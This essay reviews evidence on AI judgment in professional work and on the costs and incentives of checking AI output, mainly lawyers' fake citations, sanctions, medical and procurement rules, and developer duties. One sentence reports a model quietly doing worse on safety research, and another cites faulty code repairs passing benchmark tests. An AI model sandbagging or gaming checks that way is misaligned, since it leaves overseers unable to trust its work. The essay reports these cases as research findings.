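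A model that meets 65% of the requirements does far less than 65% of the job. If a task had ten requirements and a model had a 65% chance of meeting each, independently of the others, it would meet all ten about 1% of the time. It would need a 93% chance on each to deliver acceptable work half the time. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) repeated the exercise in November with six models, including the two in the title, and found that none met the standard for employees.

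Comparing 98% in mathematics with 65% at Epoch exaggerates the gap in one way and understates it in another. The percentages measure different things, and an office task also requires finding files, using tools and following a house style, so a model can fail it for reasons unrelated to judgment. But very few people could solve the hardest FrontierMath problems, while Epoch's own staff routinely meet its standard.

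Ease of checking does not explain every difference between fields either. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra scores a record 170 on Epoch's index for mathematics but only 164 for software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scores 167. Programs can check much of the work in both fields, though they make mistakes in both. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which, for 28.5% of the tasks sampled from a popular coding benchmark, an attacker found a faulty repair that passed the tests.

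In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) rank GPT-6.2 Astra first across 206 tasks in 11 fields, including law and finance, but call it bad at software engineering. GDPx, one of the newest tests of professional work, does not cover policy advice. Its creators left out government because they wanted the fields where frontier models will matter most commercially.

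Progress on a checklist test can be misleading. The medical model that Mahmoud and colleagues trained with the strong grader improved from 21% to about 31% on HealthBench, but judges without a checklist rated its answers to the same questions slightly worse overall. A higher score in the next generation of models could mean better medical advice, or longer answers that cover more of the list. Blind comparisons by experts, as in *GDPval*, avoid that problem but can still reward good writing over good advice.

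### Judgment that an experiment can test

The best evidence that judgment is improving comes from AI research. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured "experimental taste", the skill of choosing experiments and drawing conclusions from the results. The model being tested described each experiment and decided what to try next, but never wrote code. A fixed coding agent ran the experiments and reported back. The eight tasks included selecting training data and modelling human preferences.

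Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 researchers with recent experience at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. At least two of them attempted each task with the same coding agent and the same limit of 40 hours on one AI chip, and the best attempt became the standard. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as that standard (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), typically needing about 17 hours of computing to match a result that took the best expert 40. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

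This efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of final results has grown much more steadily, doubling every 14.6 months with no sign of acceleration. Much of the recent progress is therefore in reaching a good result sooner.

The models also had weaknesses that matter for judgment elsewhere. The strongest human researchers first measured how much results varied between runs, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to measure this variation. None of the models' 540 final submissions contained a truly new method, but neither did any of the experts'.

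Jaffe and Sherburn chose tasks that were easy to score, and the models usually saw a score within minutes of submitting something. To find out how much this helped, the researchers hid the scoring method on four tasks. The efficiency of Claude Opus 5.0, an earlier model, fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54 times. With so few tasks, the drop could be due to chance. The comparison also puts the model at a disadvantage, because the experts had been able to see their scores. If Opus 5.5 lost the same proportion, it would be about level with the experts.

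Most lawyers and policy advisers work under conditions more like the hidden version, and they wait much longer for results. The test also gave everyone a problem to solve, so it didn't measure whether models choose problems worth solving. It does show that judgment can improve quickly when repeated experiments correct it.

### Can the most consequential work be checked?

Researchers disagree about whether the most important future work will allow that kind of correction. Jason Wei, an AI researcher, argued in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025) that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train a model to do it. He added that preparing an answer key or tests beforehand can make a task easier to verify. Jan Leike, then head of alignment at OpenAI, argued in 2022 that evaluating work is easier than producing it across a wide range of tasks, including AI safety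 research.

One way to make work checkable is to split it into smaller parts. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018), Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei proposed building a training signal for hard problems from the answers to easier ones. They demonstrated it only on simple algorithmic tasks.

*Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026), from the investment company Vanguard, describes training a model to turn customers' questions into better search queries. Experts graded about 100 queries and explained their grades, and the researchers turned the explanations into four weighted criteria. They combined these with an automatic measure of whether the search had found the answer. The resulting reward distinguished between the model's attempts in 44% of groups, compared with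 6.5% for a simple pass or fail, and search results improved by up to 6%. Even a small number of expert judgments can evidently make a reward much more informative. But the researchers tested the method on general-knowledge questions, and finding a document is only a small part of deciding how someone should invest.

Christiano has also raised the opposite worry. *What failure looks like* (2019) argues that machine learning will help society pursue goals that are easy to measure more than goals that aren't. For instance, society will get better at persuading people faster than at helping them find out what is true. The economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb make a related distinction in *Prediction Machines* (2018) between prediction, which AI makes less expensive, and judgment, which they define as deciding how much each possible outcome is worth.

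John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, doubts that people can hand over work they don't understand, because a buyer without the relevant expertise will struggle to tell good work from work that merely looks good (*Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Homework To An AI?*, 2023). In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Joe Carlsmith expects experiments to be easier to evaluate than conceptual arguments, and hopes that automating the experimental work will help with the rest. Even effort can be hard to judge from outside. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that one of its models had done worse work on some safety research without saying so.

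Nobody has measured how much important work someone could check, and the answer depends on what one counts. Most hours of professional work probably go into parts that someone could check, but a few decisions about what to aim for can matter more than all those hours.

Most of the question about the faulty machines can be split into parts that a program, a lookup or a lawyer can check. But somebody has to put the statute on sales of goods on the checklist. If the checklist mentions only section 213, an answer can satisfy every criterion and still give the wrong time limit. Splitting up the problem still requires expertise, but at an earlier stage, when a lawyer writes the checklist. How well the lawyer does this can affect thousands of later answers.

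A checklist can't settle whether the owner should sue, because that depends on what the owner wants, but it can reward a model for asking. Asking helps less when the decision depends on what a whole country wants, because its citizens want different things and asking one of them won't settle the matter.

Judging how much evidence is enough seems easier to train. A researcher who trusts a lucky result will often fail to replicate it, and wrong forecasts can provide a similar correction. Both kinds of correction require many cases with known outcomes, which one-off decisions do not provide.

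Rare and severe risks are the hardest to check. Suppose one adviser puts the chance of a disaster at 1% a year and another at 0.1%, and a government has no reason to trust either more. Ten years without a disaster would be 90% likely if the higher figure is right and 99% likely if the lower one is. If those ten years pass without a disaster, the government should raise its confidence in the more optimistic adviser from 50% to only about 52%.

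## Who has to check, and why checking is skipped

A lawyer can confirm in about a minute that a case exists, but many people who know that models make mistakes still hand in work they haven't checked. Part of the reason is that the person who checks has to spend the time, while much of the harm from a missed error falls on someone else.

### What checking costs and who pays

Suppose that checking costs C, that the work contains an error with probability p, that someone catches the error with probability d, and that being caught costs the user L. Even if checking finds every error, it pays the user only when

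C < p · d · L

A lawyer with an AI-drafted brief that cites 20 cases might need ten minutes per case to open it and read the relevant passage. At $300 an hour, the full check would cost $1,000. At GPT-5.1's error rate, the brief has about a 74% chance of containing a bad citation. If there is a 10% chance that someone catches the error and the lawyer then loses $5,000, skipping the check costs an average of 0.74 × 0.10 × $5,000, or $370. That is less than the cost of checking, so a lawyer who considers only the money will file the brief unchecked.

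The $5,000 matches the fine in *Mata*, but the 10% is a guess, because nobody can count the errors that went unnoticed.

The rest of the cost falls on clients, opponents and courts. If a bad brief costs them $3,000 on average, each unchecked brief costs them an expected $2,220, more than twice the price of the check. Cheaper drafting may also lead to more filings, as Liu and colleagues warn. If the share of bad briefs halved while the number of briefs tripled, courts would receive 50% more bad ones.

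*The Verification-Value Paradox* (Yuvaraj, 2025) argues that the time lawyers spend checking AI output cancels much of the time it saves. The net gain depends on the task. If AI saves five hours of drafting, worth $1,500, the lawyer is still $500 ahead after a full check. If it saves two hours, worth $600, a lawyer who checks the output loses $400, while one who doesn't gains $230 on average. A practitioner's reply in Slaw, *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), objects that lawyers can choose which parts of a case to use AI for and can leave out legal research.

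### Which lawyers file false citations

The formula doesn't fully explain why lawyers skip checking. Looking up all 20 cases at a minute each would cost only $100 and would catch most of the errors behind the 74% figure, which counts only non-existent cases and wrong case names. Even a selfish lawyer should do this, so those who don't must believe the risk is far lower, or not think about it at all.

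In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Pfefferkorn examined 114 American cases involving lawyers, decided between June 2023 and October 2025. Of the 129 firms and public offices involved, half were solo practices and 40% were firms with 2 to 25 lawyers. The plaintiff's side submitted the false material in 56% of cases and the defence in 31%.

Small practices dominate the American legal profession, so the 90% doesn't prove that their lawyers are more careless. They tend to have less help with checking, and some lack good research subscriptions, which raises C. Plaintiffs' lawyers often work for a share of the winnings instead of an hourly fee, so they can't bill anyone for the extra three hours. That may explain part of the imbalance between the two sides, though Pfefferkorn didn't test it. Two firms with more than 1,000 lawyers were also on the list, so money doesn't fully solve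 the problem.

404 Media's *18 Lawyers Caught Using AI Explain Why They Did It* collects what lawyers told the courts. One had three days to write a brief and gave the job to a paralegal. Another, who was working for free in an unfamiliar area of law, hired a contractor and filed the draft without reviewing the cases it cited. Lawyers in Michigan said that they had a strict checking process but that their internet connection failed as a midnight deadline approached. A lawyer in Louisiana said she had mistakenly verified her citations with an AI-assisted research tool.

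Lawyers made these excuses to judges who were deciding on a punishment, so they probably exaggerated their ignorance and bad luck. The excuses still fit the formula fairly well. An hour just before a deadline is worth much more than $300, and a lawyer who trusts a colleague's draft may not know that AI was involved. If the lawyer puts the chance of an error at 2%, skipping the check seems to cost only $10, and even the one-minute lookups seem like a waste of time.

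Ignorance is a less convincing explanation than it was in 2023. Carla Wale, who directs a law library at the University of Washington, said she was surprised that lawyers were still doing this "when it's been in the news", according to Michigan Public's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026).

### Making the check worthwhile

Each common remedy changes a different part of the calculation. The figures below apply invented changes to the brief with 20 citations.

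| Change | Cost of a full check | Average cost of skipping it | Does checking pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1,000 | $370 | No |
| Software cuts the check to three minutes a case | $300 | $370 | Yes |
| Screening raises the chance of being caught to 50% | $1,000 | $1,850 | Yes |
| Being caught costs $50,000 | $1,000 | $3,700 | Yes |
| A better model cuts the chance of an error to 22% | $1,000 | $110 | No |

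As the last row shows, better models reduce the harm but also give each user less reason to look for the errors that remain. At a 22% chance of error, a full check is worth paying for only if being caught would cost more than about $45,500, compared with $13,500 at 74%.

Checking software is already very cheap to run. Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, tested ten models on 5,314 passages from court opinions, and all ten cost less than a dollar per 1,000 questions. Each passage cited a case, and the models had to pick the holding (what a court decided) it was cited for. For 1,670 passages, Demir removed the right holding from the options, so the correct answer was "none of these". Six ordinary language models still picked a holding in 38 to 86% of those passages. Jev, a model that returns a probability for each option instead of writing text, did so in 30%.

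Jev's caution also led it to reject the right holding 26% of the time. If that rate carried over to a brief with 20 sound citations, Jev would raise about five false alarms. Investigating them at ten minutes each would cost about $260, so most of the expense is still the lawyer's time. Jev might also miss three in ten unsupported citations. The best level of caution depends on how much worse a false citation is than an unnecessary check, and Demir knows of no estimate of this for legal research.

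Courts could run such software when a brief arrives, as Liu and colleagues suggest. Screening would catch errors before the other side spends money on them, though clerks would have to deal with the false alarms. Some judges want opposing lawyers to do more of the checking. The ABA Journal describes a Minnesota court that found it "troubling" that a lawyer hadn't looked up an opponent's non-existent cases. Relying on opposing lawyers also raises the chance that a lawyer who cites fake cases will be caught, but it makes the innocent side pay for the check.

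### Whether sanctions deter

Penalties have become severe in some courts. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* lists several from early 2026. A federal appeals court fined each lawyer in one case $15,000 and made them pay more than $30,000 of the other side's fees. A court in Alabama suspended a lawyer for three months and ordered him and his firm to pay over $47,000. Sanctions this large are easily enough to make checking worthwhile in the worked case. But a lawyer can't assume the penalty will be this large, since a court in Hawaii imposed only $100.

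Such penalties may deter lawyers less than *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) suggests. The paper argues that lawyers now check AI-drafted briefs because they stand to lose more if they don't. But an Indiana federal judge quoted by Liu and colleagues concluded in 2025 that "lesser sanctions have been insufficient to deter the conduct". Rodriguez (2026) writes that *Mata* was supposed to deter lawyers, yet federal courts are seeing "an alarming rise" in fictitious material. UIC Law Library counted 367 federal cases in 2025 and more than 220 in the first three months of 2026.

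None of this measures deterrence, because lawyers' use of AI also grew over the same period. The later fall in Charlotin's quarterly counts could be due to fear of sanctions, better models or delays in finding decisions. A better test would compare random samples of filings from before and after a court changed its rules with samples from a court that didn't. Sanctions probably deter some lawyers, but nobody knows how many.

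Heavier sanctions can also hurt clients. In an Oregon case on UIC's list, the court permanently dismissed the plaintiffs' claims, so they lost their lawsuit because of briefs they probably couldn't have checked themselves. Judges often go easier on lawyers who admit the mistake at once, according to beSpacific's *You won't believe the excuses lawyers have*. This leniency slightly lowers the expected penalty, but it gives lawyers a reason to correct the record quickly, which the lawyers in *Mata* failed to do.

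### Rules in law, medicine and consulting

As of December 2026, lawyers have the clearest duties. The American Bar Association's 2024 Formal Opinion 512 advises them to understand what an AI tool can and can't do, and to check its output as much as the tool and the task require. They may check less if earlier testing gives them a reasonable basis for relying on the tool. New York has adopted a model rule that requires careful review of AI-assisted filings, though judges can choose whether to apply it. Demir reports that California's state bar and Texas have proposed rules about verifying citations.

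In orders of 28 May 2026, the Supreme Court of Florida adopted a simpler rule, under which anyone who signs a filing represents that its legal authorities "exist and are accurately cited". The rule took effect on 15 June and also applies to people without lawyers. Signers vouch for the grounds of their case only to the best of their knowledge, but the new clause about citations has no such qualification, so honestly trusting a chatbot doesn't appear to be an excuse.

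The court also stopped Florida's local courts from requiring people to disclose AI use. This is sensible if the aim is accuracy, because a judge who knows that someone used ChatGPT still can't tell from that which citations are wrong. The rule covers only the authorities that a filing cites, so a brief that left out the statute on sales of goods could still comply.

American rules on clinical software focus on the product. In January 2026, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explained which decision-support tools it does not treat as medical devices, in guidance transcribed in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026). To qualify for this exclusion, a tool must support a health professional's judgment without replacing it, must not analyse medical images or signals, and must let the professional "independently review the basis" of its recommendations. Tools for urgent decisions don't qualify,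 because the FDA expects automation bias to increase when there is too little time to think.

The exemption depends on whether a doctor can review the advice, but doctors may not review it even when they can. Physicians in Qazi's first trial had time to review the advice and still often followed planted errors. The guidance classifies software that advises patients as a device, though other FDA policies exempt some of it from enforcement. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the guidance doesn't define "time critical" and includes little about AI or consumer tools. The regulatory status of a general-purpose chatbot that people use for medical advice is therefore unclear.

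In the EU, software intended to inform diagnosis or treatment is generally a medical device. The EU's AI Act adds a duty to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, and Article 14 specifically mentions automation bias. But these duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as helping judges research the law, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products regulated under other safety laws. A consultant's use of a chatbot to write a strategy report would normally fall outside both groups.

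Consultants are accountable mainly through their contracts. Australian government contracts can bind suppliers to a code of conduct (Australian Government, 2026). A supplier that breaks the code may have to fix the problem, or may lose the contract or the chance to bid for others (Australian Department of Finance, *Integrity in Procurement*, 2026). Model clauses for suppliers that use AI also require them to monitor their own supply chains (Mallesons, *The DTA's model AI clauses*). In October, the US General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for the federal government, issued an AI policy for new contracts (Will, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, 2026).

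Losing future work could cost a consulting firm far more than a refund. Deloitte repaid about A$97,000 for its flawed report, but by December 2025 Australia's finance department was reviewing its place on the list of approved suppliers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Australian Lawmakers Question Deloitte and KPMG on AI Misuse* (2025). The threat of losing work is weaker if clients never check for errors. A contract could make checking easier by requiring the firm to supply a copy of every source with the relevant passage highlighted. A Texas lawyer quoted by 404 Media began requiring this of his own staff after a clerk's AI-written draft got him into trouble.

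### What a duty of human review achieves

Most of these rules rely on a person to read the output and take responsibility for it. This can work for errors that are visible in the text, but Williams (2026) argues in *From Process to Evidence* that a reviewer can't reliably find a missing authority without redoing the research.

Williams, who works at a New York appeals court, studied the state's rules and guidance on legal AI. Lawyers are supposed to match their checking to a tool's weaknesses, but nobody has published error rates for most legal tasks. This gap leads to odd results. The court system considers general-purpose AI unsuitable for legal research and writing by its own judges and staff, yet it lets the public use the same tools for court filings if they review the output. A signature proves that someone accepted responsibility for the review, but it is little evidence of how many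 errors the review caught.

*Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, a 2026 analysis of AI in policing, argues that institutions using general-purpose AI cannot have both real oversight and the promised time savings. This is too strong for work that is quicker to check than to produce. For example, a good quotation that can take an hour to find takes seconds to confirm. The argument is much more convincing when the checker has to look for omissions or judge recommendations.

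When errors are rare, reviewers tend to read less carefully because they keep finding nothing wrong. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites research on clinical summaries written by language models, which found hallucinations in 1.47% of cases and omissions in 3.45%. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes how people who must approve every decision start rubber-stamping as the volume grows. It recommends reserving individual approval for decisions that are high-value or affect vulnerable people.

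Some organisations may also want a reviewer mainly for show. According to *Humanwashing* (2026), rules that exempt systems with a human role encourage companies to claim a "human in the loop" without explaining what that person does. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) proposes testing whether reviewers have the expertise, time, evidence and authority to reject an output. A hospital or law firm could do this by slipping known errors into drafts and counting how many its reviewers catch. Airports similarly test baggage screeners by adding images of weapons to X-rays of luggage.

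### People with no professional to ask

Comparing a chatbot with a careful lawyer or doctor can be misleading, because many people have neither. Williams cites an estimate that low-income Americans get too little help, or none, with 92% of their civil legal problems. Someone who doesn't answer a debt lawsuit usually loses by default, however weak the claim.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30 in 100 people sued over a debt would write an adequate answer on their own. With a chatbot, 60 would, but the court would reject 10 of those answers for false citations. The chatbot would still help 20 more people defend themselves. The 10 bad filings burden the court and the lenders' lawyers, but a ban on chatbots would do more harm to the 20 people who could no longer defend themselves.

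AI advice should be compared with what people would do without it, which sometimes means using other sources. Bean and colleagues found that chatbot users chose what to do no better than people who relied on their usual sources. Williams found no research on whether people without lawyers can judge the quality of AI-written legal documents, so nobody knows how often cases like the invented example occur.

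Many of these users probably don't check. *Credible, Not Always Correct* (2026) analysed 153 Reddit users' accounts of getting legal advice from AI. A minority compared several models' answers, and some asked other users before acting. Most accounts didn't mention checking. Some of their writers may have checked without saying so, and Reddit users aren't typical of everyone with a legal problem. But the pattern fits the effort involved, since someone without a legal database may need hours to check what a lawyer could check in ten minutes.

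Heavier sanctions make little sense for this group. Someone who can't afford a lawyer probably can't pay a $15,000 fine, and someone who fears the fine may stop defending the case instead of checking more carefully. Free access to court decisions and clear instructions for looking them up would help more. Liu and colleagues note that American courts' guides for people without lawyers generally don't mention AI, false citations or the penalties for filing them.

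### What developers owe

Developers can do some checks much more cheaply than users can. A model with access to a legal database could look up every case in an answer before showing it, which would cost very little compared with a lawyer's $100 for the same lookups. Liu and colleagues recommend building such checks into free models, and having those models decline legal questions they can't handle or pass them to a stronger model. The checks matter most in free models because their users are the least likely to have another way to check.

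There is also a legal argument for expecting this. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) treats language models' false statements as a foreseeable engineering risk, not a random glitch, because the models are built to produce plausible text. Courts commonly expect companies to take reasonable precautions against harm they can foresee. But after *Mata*, lawyers can foresee false citations too, so the argument better supports sharing responsibility with developers than shifting all of it to them.

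Built-in checks could also make users less careful. If a green tick beside a citation confirms only that the case exists, the developer should say so. Pfefferkorn similarly argues that a company's marketing shouldn't drown out its warnings.

Making developers pay for every wrong answer could also do harm. Companies might protect themselves by refusing all legal and medical questions, which would hurt people with no professional to ask. A narrower duty seems more reasonable. It would hold developers responsible for errors they could easily have caught, such as non-existent cases and false quotations, and require them to publish how often each version of a model, including the free one, makes mistakes on common legal and medical tasks. A lawyer with those figures could at least estimate p realistically.
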